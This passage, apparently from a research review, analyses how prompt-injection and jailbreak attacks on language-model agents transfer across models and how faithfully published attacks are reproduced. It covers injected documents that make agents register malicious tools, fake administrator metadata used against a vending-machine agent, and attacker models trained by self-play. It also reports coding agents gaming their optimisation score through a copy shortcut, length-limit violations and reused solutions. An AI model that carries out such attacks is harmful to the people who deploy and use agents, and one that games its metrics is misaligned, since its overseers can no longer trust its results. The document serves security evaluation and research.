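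One pair of tests shows why the gap was so large. In the stored version, the user's message openly describes a suspicious tool from an unverified server and tells the agent not to act on untrusted content, and the agent refuses. In CART's version, the user asks for a summary of a supplier's file that contains an instruction to register an outside connector, and the agent registers it. A content filter then blocks the agent's final reply, so a judge that read only the reply would have recorded a safe outcome.

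Besides changing the wording here, CART moved the attack from the user's message into a document and removed the warning. Its advantage may therefore come more from choosing a better surface than from learning across rounds. Sending the Challenger's first scenarios to the targets without feedback would have helped separate the two effects. Zhang and colleagues report no confidence intervals. They also caution that CART's failure rates do not estimate how often agents fail in normal use, because the program concentrates on weaknesses it has already found.

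*X-AgentRed* (2026) also builds scenarios from tool descriptions, but it works backwards from the harm. It connects 914 tools in a graph with 29,367 directed links, about 3.5% of those possible. It then starts at a tool that could cause a chosen harm and follows links back at random to find sequences of calls that might lead there. Like ASPIRE, it writes the user's messages and adapts them to the agent's replies, so its results also depend on what the simulated user asks.

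The Challenger can learn from a list of tools what an agent might be able to do, but not what its permissions allow. CART's simulated agent can have a shell, a database and an email account at once, but many real agents do not have all three. The most common failure in CART's agent tests was registering a malicious tool, which was also the category with the most tests. An agent without permission to add tools could not fail in this way. Its owner should remove that category before the run so that CART uses those tests on actions the agent can take.

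## Do attacks, strategies and search methods carry over to other systems?

A tester facing an unfamiliar agent can often start from an attack that worked on another system. The simplest option is to reuse a *fixed text*, an injection copied word for word. The tester can also reuse a *strategy*, the idea behind a text, such as presenting the attacker's action as a routine step in the user's task, and reword it for each target. Or the tester can take the *algorithm* that found the text and run it again on the new system.

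Papers use "transfer" for reusing an attack text, a strategy or a search algorithm, but each requires something different from the new target. A copied text only has to be placed where the agent will read it. Rewording a strategy works better with some feedback from the target, and an algorithm can run only if the target returns the information it needs to compute its score. For example, Hofer and colleagues found that texts GCG produced on Qwen3-4B almost never worked on GPT-5, but they could not test GCG itself on GPT-5 because they did not have the model's weights.

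### Copying a text to another model

A public competition has produced a large collection of fixed injection texts for study. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the competition with British and American government AI institutes and several model developers. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer screen.

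Each scenario stopped a conversation just before the agent read outside content, and the participant filled in one gap in that content. In most scenarios, the text had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and keep any sign of it out of its final reply to the user. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply. Participants could read the conversation so far and knew which action they had to cause, so they had more information than most outsiders would.

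The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are low partly because Dziemian and colleagues divided successes by all attempts, including trial runs that participants never submitted for judging. In the main rounds, at least one attack worked against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario. They then ran the resulting 2,679 attacks on all 13 models and two others, leaving out the screen-based scenarios for models that can't read images. The table shows some of the results.

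| Target | Share of the collected attacks that worked |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B (Alibaba) | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier (Amazon) | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 45% |
| Kimi K2 without thinking (Moonshot) | 35% |
| Kimi K2 with thinking (Moonshot) | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 2.5% |

The experiment changed the model but kept each text in its original scenario, with the same user task, tools and injection point. A tester who moves a text to a different agent changes all of these, and should probably expect lower rates than those in the table.

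The rates also include attacks rerun on the model they had first broken. Opus 4.5's rate of 2.5% is about 67 successes in 2,679 attacks. Of those attacks, 44 had first broken Opus 4.5, and at least half of the 44 worked again. So at most about 45 (1.7%) of the 2,635 attacks that had first broken other models also worked on Opus 4.5.

### Attacks on resistant models travel further

Attacks transferred very unevenly between models. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B worked about 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% on the more vulnerable models. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack strong enough to overcome thorough safety training exploits a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, and that many models share this weakness.

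The scenarios may also explain why these attacks transfer. Opus 4.5 failed in only about a third of them, so its 44 attacks come from scenarios where even a resistant model could be manipulated. Other models are probably easier to manipulate in those scenarios, whatever the attack text. Comparing attacks from different source models within the same scenario would separate the strength of the text from the difficulty of the scenario. Participants could also develop a text on one model before trying it on another, which would make transfer look easier than it is.

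Some failures to transfer may be due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack once per model, and many attacks failed when rerun on the model they had originally broken. If an attack works 50% of the time on its source model, a 40% success rate on another model is only slightly lower. A tester should therefore run each attack repeatedly on its source model and compare the success rate on the new target with that rate instead of with 100%.

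Dziemian and colleagues published 95 of the attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B and on none of the closed models. This selection makes the set safer to release but a poor test of closed models. Its success rate would be close to zero on every closed model in the competition, even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was successfully attacked in every scenario. The 95 are about a third of the 276 collected attacks on Qwen3 VL 235B, so they don't show that attacks on open models generally fail on closed ones. If they include every attack that failed on all the closed models, the other two thirds worked on at least one closed model.

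The competition's conditions also differed from normal use because the organisers turned off thinking, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, for most of the models and asked developers to switch off any separate filters. The models date from 2025. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026 and describes a public bug bounty for the agent software that companies deploy.

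### From a template to a strategy

Some attacks needed only small changes to work on other scenarios and models. Dziemian and colleagues searched the successful attacks for near-copies and found a group of 63 that covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. One participant wrote all 63 attacks, which told the model that it was inside a simulation and offered it a fake set of controls.

This group leaves out the template's failures, so it shows how widely a template can work but not how often. Across the whole competition, attempts that presented the task as a simulation, game or fiction succeeded 3.7% of the time, barely above the overall average of about 3.2%.

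The same is true of most strategies. Dziemian and colleagues had a language model label every attempt with any of 27 strategies that applied. Imitating the target model's own reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%, and 24 of the 27 strategies had rates between 3.0% and 4.3%. Attempts had four labels on average, which blurs the differences between strategies, and a few determined participants could account for most of the attempts with a given label. Still, a tester who knows that a strategy has worked before can infer little about whether a particular version of it will work. The most successful strategies also differed between agents that call tools, write code and use a screen.

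### GPT-Red learns to adapt its attacks

OpenAI has trained an attacker model to do the rewording. The model, described in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), learned by *self-play*, in which the attacker and the models it attacks train against each other. OpenAI made all the measurements reported here and keeps GPT-Red for internal use, so outsiders can't repeat them.

One round of training has five steps:

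1. The program chooses a task, a defender model, a goal for the attacker and a place where the attacker may write, such as the body of one email.
2. GPT-Red receives the user's latest message and the original content. It writes an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it, within a limit on queries.
3. GPT-Red submits a final text. If the text breaks the rules, for example by changing something that a real attacker could not reach, its reward is 0.
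4. The defender continues its task with the final text in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and completing the user's task.
5. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Training it took about as much computation as OpenAI had used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. During training, GPT-Red could sometimes see the defender's whole run and could often see its token probabilities. Its results therefore apply to an attacker whose access is closer to a developer's than to an outsider's.

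The choice of defenders affected what GPT-Red learned. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker model often settled on one narrow type of attack. Wallace and colleagues then trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders and tested the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. Many of these attacks failed. They conclude that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's weakness. Its ability to find a suitable text carried over between defenders more than any of the texts did.

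Fixed attack texts did carry over to older models. Wallace and colleagues took attacks from GPT-Red's training and replayed them on earlier GPT-5 models, where they succeeded more often, in some cases nearly twice as often. That fits the competition's finding that attacks transfer most easily from resistant models to vulnerable ones.

### What the 84% measures

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on its own copy of the competition's scenarios, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The scenarios and goals differed from those in training. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a post that accompanied the preprint, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%.

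The 13% figure for humans seems to be the average success rate of individual attacks, and is probably not the share of scenarios that people broke. The preprint calls the measure an average attack success rate. Dziemian and colleagues collected 109 successful attacks on GPT-5.1 and took no more than nine from any scenario, so people must have broken it in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or 32%. If 13% is the average for individual attacks, the preprint compares an attack that GPT-Red had refined against the target with a typical human one, and the best human attack for each scenario would have scored higher than 13%.

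Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 without attack training. It did about as well as the human testers when it wrote a single attack without trying it on the target, and much better when it could query the target and revise. GPT-Red did better still, even with the same number of queries. So practice on the target and attack training both contributed to GPT-Red's lead over the human testers. Wallace and colleagues add that the result does not show that GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may think of kinds of attack or scenarios that it would miss.

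The scenarios were new to GPT-Red, but the target was an OpenAI model. GPT-Red had itself started as an OpenAI model and had trained against others up to GPT-5.5, so the test does not show how well it would do against Claude or Gemini.

### A vending machine and a coding agent

In two further tests, GPT-Red attacked different agents. One was Vendy, an agent built by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of Vendy and a close simulation of it to practise on before attacking the real agent. GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to make Vendy order a new item worth at least $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. The attack included false metadata that made the message appear to come from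 a trusted administrator.

The test shows that an attack developed on a good copy can work on the real system without further practice there. A tester with a faithful simulation of an agent can use it the same way. But the test covers only one agent, and OpenAI does not report how many attempts GPT-Red needed, how an untrained model would have performed, or how the results would change with a less accurate copy. Vendy takes messages directly from customers, so the attack is more like impersonating someone in conversation than hiding an instruction in a document.

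The other test used Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 each tried to make it leak data in ten new scenarios. Both used a test program that GPT-Red had not trained with, which let them choose which scenario to attack next and apply lessons from earlier ones. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red broke harder ones.

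This is OpenAI's best evidence for the value of attack training. Both attackers started from the same model and worked under the same conditions, and OpenAI compared them by tokens used. But ten scenarios with three runs each are too few to estimate the benefit precisely.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the competition's scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate against the new model fell below 4%. An earlier version of GPT-Red had discovered direct injections that imitate the target's own reasoning. Their success rate fell from above 95% on GPT-5.1 to below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. The same strategy had averaged only 4.3% in the competition. The two tests differ in many ways, including the kind of injection, but the gap again suggests that how well an attacker carries out a strategy matters more than which strategy it uses. GPT-5.6's resistance to GPT-Red is weaker evidence about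 other attackers, because OpenAI trained the model on GPT-Red's attacks.

### Claudini searches for new algorithms

*Claudini* (2026) describes coding agents that improve the search algorithm and leave the writing of attacks to it. The agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, began with 33 published methods and their results. Most of these methods are relatives of GCG, and all of them search for a short string of tokens that makes a chosen output likely. In each round, an agent does the following:

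1. It reads the code and results of the existing methods.
2. It proposes a new version and writes it as a program.
3. It runs the program on a set of training targets with a fixed amount of computation.
4. It examines the result and adds the new method to the library for the next round.

The budget counts arithmetic operations, including those used to compute gradients. Running a model forward takes about `2 × parameters × tokens` operations, and computing gradients adds about twice that number. For a model with seven billion parameters and 25 tokens of input and output, the main budget of 10¹⁷ operations allows about 286,000 forward runs, close to the 256,000 evaluations in GCG's usual configuration.

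The transfer experiment used an artificial task in which each method had to find 15 tokens that made a model produce ten random tokens. Because these ten tokens were random, a method couldn't succeed by exploiting what the model was already inclined to write. The agents developed their methods on three open models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B), switching models when progress slowed.

The researchers then ran the best methods on the injection-resistant Meta-SecAlign-70B. The target output was a single fixed word, and the test used 50 ordinary user instructions. The top method from Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on all 50, and so did one from Kimi K2.6. The best published method reached 82%, even after its settings were tuned with Optuna, a standard program for this. On an eight-billion-parameter version of the same model, the Kimi method reached 92% and the Claude method reached 84%.

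Only the algorithm carried over in this experiment, and it found new strings by running from scratch on Meta-SecAlign-70B with full access to the weights. The task was also much easier to specify than an attack on an agent, which usually has to make the agent produce a correct tool call. AutoInject, which uses only outcomes, had reached about 22% on AgentDojo against a model of the same name. The gap reflects the differences in access and task at least as much as the quality of the methods.

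In another experiment, the agents developed methods directly on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. They used one harmful request for development and 40 others for testing. Two independent runs produced methods with success rates of 75% and 80%, compared with 47.5% for the best published method. The methods carried over to new requests, but this experiment didn't test them on another model.

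An earlier abstract of *Claudini* gave different figures. It put the best new method at 40% on the safeguard model and the published methods at 10% or less. On Meta-SecAlign-70B, the best published method scored 56% in the earlier abstract and 82% in the revised version. The new method scored 100% in both, so its lead shrank from 44 percentage points to 18. An algorithm's advantage depends heavily on how much effort goes into the methods it is compared with.

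### Where the new algorithms did worse

The averages in *Claudini* hide large differences between models. The table compares GCG, the tuned published method with the best average, and the Claude-written method that reached 100% on Meta-SecAlign-70B. It gives the loss on random outputs the agents had not seen, where lower is better.

| Model | GCG | Best tuned published method | Claude's method |
|---|---|---|---|
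| Qwen-2.5-7B (used in development) | 7.62 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B (used in development) | 4.15 | 3.16 | 4.49 |
| Gemma-7B (used in development) | 5.04 | 3.27 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B (new) | 1.78 | 1.86 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3-8B (new) | 3.55 | 2.01 | 0.77 |

Claude's method did worse than ordinary GCG on Llama-2-7B, even though the agents had used that model during development. It did better than GCG on both new models. The algorithm with the best average may not be the best one for a particular target, so it makes sense to try several.

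A good score in development can also be misleading. An agent running GPT-5.5 noticed that the starting string was long enough to hold a copy of the wanted output. Copying it in gave the agent the lowest test loss of any agent on Qwen-2.5-7B, but the method did worse than the tuned published methods on Meta-SecAlign-70B. In the safeguard experiment, Claude ran out of real improvements and began exceeding the string's length limit and reusing earlier solutions, which improved its training score but did not help on new requests. Testing on unseen cases revealed Claude's tricks but not GPT-5.5's shortcut, because the shortcut also worked on unseen random outputs. The researchers told the agent not to use the shortcut and left it out of their main comparison.

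The agents depended on the published library. When they started with only GCG and internet access, Claude's best training loss rose from 0.12 to 2.12, and GPT-5.5's from 1.06 to 6.03. Most new methods combined parts of old ones and adjusted their settings. *Claudini* reports no fundamentally new algorithm, though some techniques for escaping dead ends in the search were original.

### An algorithm still needs access

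Most of the library's methods and all of the new ones compute gradients, so they can't run on a model that is available only through its text output. A tester without the weights can use them in two main ways.

One option is to run the algorithm on an open model and copy the resulting text to the real target. Only that fixed text carries over, so this approach has all the problems of fixed texts. Longer optimisation on the open model may also make transfer worse, as it did for Zou and colleagues.

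A tester can also replace the gradient with random guesses, which did at least as well in Hofer and colleagues' test but still requires output probabilities. *Claudini* found the opposite when the target outputs were random. GCG, which uses gradients, had an average loss of 4.43, compared with 13.01 for the random search from *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*. Gradients may matter more when the model is unlikely to produce the target output on its own. If so, a tester might do without them when the target is an ordinary sentence of agreement, but not when it is an exact and unusual string.

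To attack an agent, an algorithm that optimises the loss also needs the rest of the agent's input, or a good guess at it. In the Meta-SecAlign-70B test, the researchers had the full input.

### Comparing the three

| What carries over | What happens on the new target | What the target must provide | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed text | Someone plants the text unchanged | A place where the agent will read it | About 0% to 81% between models in the same scenario (Dziemian and colleagues) |
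| A strategy | An attacker rewords it, usually after practice | Replies or outcomes, from the target or a close copy | 84% on GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) |
| An algorithm | The search runs again from the beginning | Whatever the algorithm measures, often gradients | 100% on Meta-SecAlign-70B (*Claudini*) |

Readers can't use the rates in the last column to rank the three approaches, because the targets, tasks and definitions of success differ. The studies also don't control for three other factors.

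In the competition, Claude and GPT models resisted attacks better than most others. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant relation between resistance and general ability, as measured by a test of scientific knowledge. They think a model's family and training matter more. But models in a family share data, safety training and a developer, so the competition can't show which of these makes an attack carry over. GPT-Red's published tests against named models use only OpenAI models. *Claudini* calls Meta-SecAlign-70B unrelated to the models used in development, but it derives from Meta's Llama 3, and the development models included Meta's Llama 2.

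Results can depend on the attacker's ability. About 50 participants accounted for roughly 88% of the activity in the competition, so its results show what a small group of skilled people could do. *Claudini*'s results vary with the coding agent. GPT-5.5's best legitimate method reached 92% on Meta-SecAlign-70B, while GLM-5.1 did not beat the tuned published methods on the random-output task. A tester who repeats the procedure with a weaker agent may get a worse algorithm.

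The budgets behind these results differ. Participants in the competition made 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12,000 on Opus 4.5. GPT-Red's success rate does not account for its training. *Claudini* gives every method the same computation per attack, but developing Claude's methods also took about 100 experiments, plus the cost of running the agents. The tuning program had 100 trials for each of 25 published methods, or 2,500 in all, but only on Qwen-2.5-7B. Claude's methods were tested on three models during development, which may partly explain why they carried over better.

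A fairer comparison would test all three approaches on the same cases and the same unfamiliar agent, with the same number of calls to that agent. It would also count calls to a simulation separately, because a method that needs thousands of practice attempts on an accurate copy is of little use to someone who can't build one.

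## When is an adapted attack still the published attack?

Reusing an optimiser on another system nearly always means rewriting part of it. The tester has to connect it to a new interface, choose settings that the paper left out, and often replace a model that its developer has withdrawn. If the rewritten attack fails, the target may be robust or the tester may have reproduced the attack badly, and the success rate alone isn't enough to tell which. The same doubt arises when researchers report that a new method beat an old one, because they often adapted the old one themselves.

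### Three kinds of fidelity

*Fidelity* is how closely a port matches the original attack. A port can match it in three respects:

- *Procedure*: the steps and their order, the prompts, the settings, and the rules for retrying and stopping.
- *Conditions*: the target, the test cases, the judge, the query budget and the way of counting successes.
- *Result*: the published ASR.

Any one of these can hold without the others. Fang and colleagues copied a jailbreak called ISA, which rewords a request so that its intent looks harmless. The core logic of their copy matched the original code, but its attack success rate was 56% instead of the published 72%. They suspect the gap comes from small differences in how the two programs format messages and limit the length of replies.

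A different procedure can also produce a matching result. Two unrelated attacks that each break 30 of the same 50 requests both have an ASR of 60%, but they may have as few as ten successes in common. Matching conditions alone are even weaker evidence that a port is still the published attack, since any new attack can run on an old benchmark with the same judge and budget.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on what counts as success, which goals the attacker might have, what the attacker can do, and how the tester combines repeated attempts. Two ASRs are comparable only if they estimate comparable probabilities and the judge measures success accurately. The paper gives the example of a medical trial that compares three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year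 survival under a new one. Comparing a port's best of four attempts with the original's single attempt is unfair in the same way, and adding patients or test cases would not fix either comparison.

Even a minor setting like temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, can affect comparisons between an adapted attack and the original. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures. As the temperature rose, the average success rate of a single attempt stayed mostly flat, but the success probabilities of individual prompts became much more varied. An adapted attack that changes the temperature could therefore match the original's success rate on single attempts but differ from it on the best of many attempts.

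### How Jailbreak Foundry copies an attack

Fang and colleagues built Jailbreak Foundry to turn papers into working attacks automatically. It uses three language-model agents, followed by a test:

1. The *planner*, Gemini 3 Pro, reads the paper, its appendices and any code its authors released. It writes a specification that lists the algorithm's steps, prompts and settings.
2. The *coder*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, writes the attack from the specification and checks that it runs.
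3. The *auditor*, GPT-5.1 Codex, compares the code with the specification line by line, without running it. A missing step, a wrong default or an undocumented change in behaviour is enough for a rejection. The coder then revises the code, up to a fixed number of audits.
4. The program runs the attack under the paper's own conditions and compares the ASR with the published one. If it is more than 10 percentage points too low, another agent, Claude Code, gets one chance to find and repair the fault.

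The audit checks the procedure, while the test matches the conditions and checks the result. Building a copy took 28 minutes on average.

The auditor's main weakness is that it works from the planner's specification. The system's instructions tell the coder and the auditor not to read the paper, so if the planner misunderstands a step, the coder can implement the mistake exactly and the auditor can approve it. For a multi-turn attack called GTA, a bad plan did more damage than no plan. The ASR was 100% with the original planner, 94% with no planner, and 46% when Fang and colleagues used a different model, Kimi K2.5, as the planner.

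GTA's published ASR is 100%, and the copy made without an auditor reached 98%. A tester could not tell from these scores alone which copies had gone through the full process.

### What an average gap of 0.26 points hides

Fang and colleagues copied 30 jailbreaks, 22 of them with the help of the original code. They usually tested each copy on the most recent GPT model in the original paper's main results. The copies' success rates averaged 0.26 points higher than the published ones, which Fang and colleagues describe as high fidelity.

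The average is so small because copies that scored too high cancel out copies that scored too low. Individual gaps ranged from -16 points for ISA to +20 for SATA-MLM, which masks keywords in a request and has the model fill them in.

| Distance from the published ASR | Copies that scored lower | Copies that scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 points | 2 | 4 |
| More than 5, up to 10 points | 5 | 1 |
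| Up to 5 points | 7 | 9 |

The other two copies matched exactly. So 18 of the 30 came within 5 points and 24 within 10. That is a respectable result for an automatic system, but a much weaker claim than an average error of a quarter of a point.

The mean absolute gap, which ignores the direction of each error, is a better summary. Fang and colleagues give it as 5.7 points, but three of the gaps in their table don't match the ASRs. The table prints +1.2 for QueryAttack, -2.2 for RTS-Attack and -6.3 for TrojFill, while subtracting the published ASR from the copy's ASR gives +1.8, -4.2 and -9.5. With the recalculated gaps, the mean absolute gap is about 5.9 points and the signed average is +0.26. With the printed gaps, they are 5.7 and +0.41, so the two averages that Fang and colleagues report can't both come from the same set of gaps. The averages change little, but TrojFill's copy is 3.2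 points further from the original than its printed gap suggests.

The eight copies made from the paper alone scored 4.5 points too low on average, and the 22 made with the original code scored 2.0 points too high, so the errors mostly cancel in the overall average. These groups contain different attacks, so the difference may not be entirely due to the code.

### An attack that works too well is also a deviation

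Jailbreak Foundry repairs a copy only when its ASR is too low. Six copies got a second pass, which shrank their average ASR gap from -16.2 to -7.6 points. That 8.6-point improvement in six of the 30 attacks raised the overall average gap by about 1.7 points; without it, the average would have been about -1.5. The four copies that scored more than 10 points too high got no second pass.

The rule for accepting a repair is also one-sided. The program keeps the new version if its attack success rate is at least as high as the old one's, so it would accept a repair that turned a gap of -12 points into one of +20. Success rates vary from run to run, so keeping the higher of two runs raises the average even if the repair changed nothing. Investigating every gap larger than 10 points, in either direction, would have tested fidelity more fairly.

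A port that scores higher than the published attack may have added something to it. Fang and colleagues attribute the 20-point gap for SATA-MLM, which scored 68% as published and 88% as ported, partly to stronger retries and a more consistent focus on the main masked keyword. The auditor should block procedural changes like these unless the specification includes them. The port may be a better attack, which helps someone who wants the strongest one possible, but its score should not count as evidence about the published version.

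Fang and colleagues' test of the auditor has a similar problem. Removing the auditor lowered the ASR of ReNeLLM, an attack that rewrites requests and places them in a fictional scenario, from 72.4% to 56.0%. They treat the drop as a loss, but the copy made without the auditor was much closer to the published figure of 58.9%. This single run doesn't show that the auditor is harmful, but it does show that they were measuring how strong the attack was rather than how faithful it was to the original.

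Three of the original papers also used human judges, whereas Fang and colleagues used GPT-4o. Judges disagree about which replies are jailbreaks, so a small gap between the original and reproduced results for these attacks could mean that the copy is faithful and GPT-4o judges much as the humans did, or that the copy is weaker and GPT-4o is more lenient.

Sampling error makes individual gaps harder to interpret. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) repeats a general warning that small evaluations give wide confidence intervals. For example, TAP's published ASR on GPT-4o is 94%, from 50 requests, and the copy reached 86%. If the copy also ran on 50 requests, it had four fewer successes. The 95% confidence intervals would then be roughly 84% to 98% for the published result and 74% to 93% for the copy. These overlap, so the eight-point gap may be due to chance.

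### What papers leave out

To measure how much the original code helps, Fang and colleagues had a coding agent reimplement five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper and the code. The agent could read the code but did not run it. The average attack success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, compared with 77.0% in the original papers.

| Attack | Published | Copied from the paper | Copied from paper and code |
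|---|---|---|---|
| EquaCode | 87.1% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| ABJ | 82.1% | 81.8% | 87.0% |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 54.3% | 64.4% |
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 53.2% | 88.0% |
| GTA | 100.0% | 51.4% | 100.0% |

Most of the paper-only figures here are the attack's main score minus the gain that Fang and colleagues report for it. These rows average 66.3% and 87.1%, which differ slightly from the averages they give.

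The original code mattered most for SATA-MLM and GTA, which need a lot of supporting code. EquaCode fills in a template, which a paper can print in full. A longer attack also needs rules for when to retry, what to do with a badly formatted reply and how to pass text from one step to the next. The original code contained defaults that the papers didn't state, including longer descriptions of the roles models should play and strict markers around the text they should return. Without these defaults, a helper model may return something the program can't use, and the attempt fails before a proper attack reaches the target.

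But for four of the five attacks, the copy made from the paper alone came closer to the published ASR than the copy made with the code. The exception, GTA, lost nearly 49 points without the code, enough to dominate the average. Fang and colleagues chose some of the five because their copies of those attacks had exceeded the published results by the most, so it is not surprising that the versions with code scored too high. The experiment gives little support to the idea that having the code brings a copy closer to the original, though it is good evidence that papers omit details an attack needs.

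A tester who ports an attack from a paper should therefore be cautious about a low score, particularly if the attack has many steps. A tester who concluded that the target was robust from the copy of GTA built from the paper alone would have been wrong about half the time.

### Checking what the program does

Comparing how two programs behave gives more direct evidence about whether they follow the same procedure than comparing their scores. Fang and colleagues did this for Past-Tense, a jailbreak that rewrites a request in the past tense up to 20 times. They ran the original and the copy on three requests. Both programs succeeded on the same two and failed on the third after all 20 rewrites. For one of the successes, both needed a single rewrite, and for the other, the original needed one and the copy needed three. Three requests are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that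 both programs retry and stop in the same way.

They also compared four copies by hand with the original code, scoring each copy from 0 to 2 on each of eight criteria, such as control flow, prompts and search budget. All four passed, with scores between 12 and 16 out of 16. The scoring is somewhat generous, because a criterion that doesn't apply earns full marks. ReNeLLM passed with 13 despite its gap of +13.5 points.

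The manual check of ReNeLLM also found that the original uses a random temperature for each call, while the copy always uses 0.5. The automatic auditor had accepted this copy on the first attempt, although its rules require it to reject copies with mismatched settings. Fang and colleagues consider the difference minor, and it may be. They did not manually check the copies of SATA-MLM, ISA or SCP, which include the largest gaps in both directions.

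### One copy, ten targets

A port that reproduces the published result on one model can have a very different attack success rate on another. Fang and colleagues ran all 30 ports on ten models, with the same harmful requests and GPT-4o as the judge. EquaCode's success rate ranged from 2% on GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to 100% on GPT-3.5-Turbo. JAIL-CON-CIT's ranged from 0% on the same OpenAI open model to 100% on Qwen3-14B.

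The copy of TAP scored 0% on GPT-5.1 after reaching 86% on GPT-4o. A tester who had tried it only on GPT-5.1 couldn't have told whether the program was broken, but the GPT-4o result makes that unlikely. A tree search might still be able to break GPT-5.1, because the copy kept the original's settings and a stronger attacker model might have done better.

The ranking of methods also changed with the target. On GPT-4, attacks that revise their prompts using the target's replies had an average ASR of 71.5%, compared with 45.0% for attacks that draw many random variants. On GPT-5.1, the random-variant attacks did better, with 50.9% compared with 26.8%. A method that beat another on a paper's target can therefore lose to it on a tester's target, even if the tester ports both perfectly.

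These comparisons use the same data and judge for every attack, but not the same compute budget. Fang and colleagues ran each attack with its original settings, which preserves the procedure but gives some attacks far more computation than others. PAIR and GTA both had high success rates but used many more tokens per request than ReNeLLM or EquaCode. Giving every attack the same budget would have made the comparison fairer, but the reimplementations would have been less faithful to the published attacks.

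### Is TAP for agents still TAP?

Jailbreak Foundry reproduces text-only jailbreaks without turning them into another kind of attack. Adapting a jailbreak to target an agent requires bigger changes, as Hofer and colleagues found when they adapted TAP to prompt injection. Some of their changes connect the same search to a new kind of target, while others alter the search itself.

A change is an *interface substitution* if the original and the port, given the same candidates with the same scores, would keep the same ones and stop at the same point. Otherwise, it is a *change to the algorithm*. Changes of model or settings need their own category, because the original pseudocode by Mehrotra and colleagues leaves these for the user to supply.

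| Change in the port by Hofer and colleagues | Category |
|---|---|
| The attack text appears in a tool's result instead of the user's message | Interface |
| The attacker model sees the agent's tool calls | Interface |
| The judge compares the response with the tool calls the attacker wants | Interface |
| The program can average the scores of repeated trials | Interface |
| GPT-5 replaces Vicuna-13B as the attacker model, and GPT-5-mini replaces GPT-4 as the judge | Models |
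| The tree is smaller and has three starting points | Settings |
| There is no filter for off-topic prompts | Algorithm |
| The search stops at a chosen average score instead of a perfect 10 | Algorithm |
| One search looks for a text that works on many tasks | Algorithm |

Some of these are debatable. Averaging repeated scores looks like a new step, but it restores some of the stability of the original setup. Mehrotra and colleagues ran their targets at temperature 0 where possible, so that the same prompt would normally get the same reply, whereas an agent's behaviour varies more. The new judge is also more than a translation of the old one, because it rewards an agent for starting on the attacker's task.

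A change's category doesn't indicate how much it will affect the ASR. When Mehrotra and colleagues removed the off-topic filter from the original TAP, its success rate on GPT-4-Turbo fell from 84% to 72%. Switching the attacker model changed the task-universal port's ASR on Qwen3-4B about fourfold. So a change that leaves the algorithm intact can affect the ASR more than one that removes a step, and a report should describe both.

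The prompts are even harder to classify. Hofer and colleagues gave the attacker model a list of injection strategies and told it that it was carrying out a defensive security assessment, which made refusals less common. The original TAP also gave its attacker model a long prompt with examples, so such a prompt is part of the method. But the new prompt adds ideas about how to attack, which may account for some of the port's success. Running the old search with the new list of strategies, and a single round without any search, would help separate the effect of the search from that of the new strategies.

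Mehrotra and colleagues set a useful precedent for naming adapted attacks when they tested reduced versions of their own method, TAP. They called the version without the off-topic filter TAP-No-Prune, and the one that writes a single new prompt at a time TAP-No-Branch. By that standard, the per-task port is an agent version of TAP-No-Prune, with a different stopping rule and GPT-5 as its attacker model. The task-universal port would be better described as "a task-universal search based on TAP", because it searches for a reusable pair of passages, while the original searches for a complete prompt.

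Hofer and colleagues explain most of these changes, so their readers can judge for themselves. The short name can mislead readers when someone else copies the number. Chen and colleagues list the port in a table simply as "TAP", with the lower ASR from the run that used GPT-5-mini as the attacker model. The run with GPT-5 scored slightly above AutoInject. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier version of the study, Hofer's master's thesis of December 2025, which may not have included the stronger run. A label such as "TAP port, GPT-5-mini attacker" would have shown readers that the comparison depended on the choice of model.

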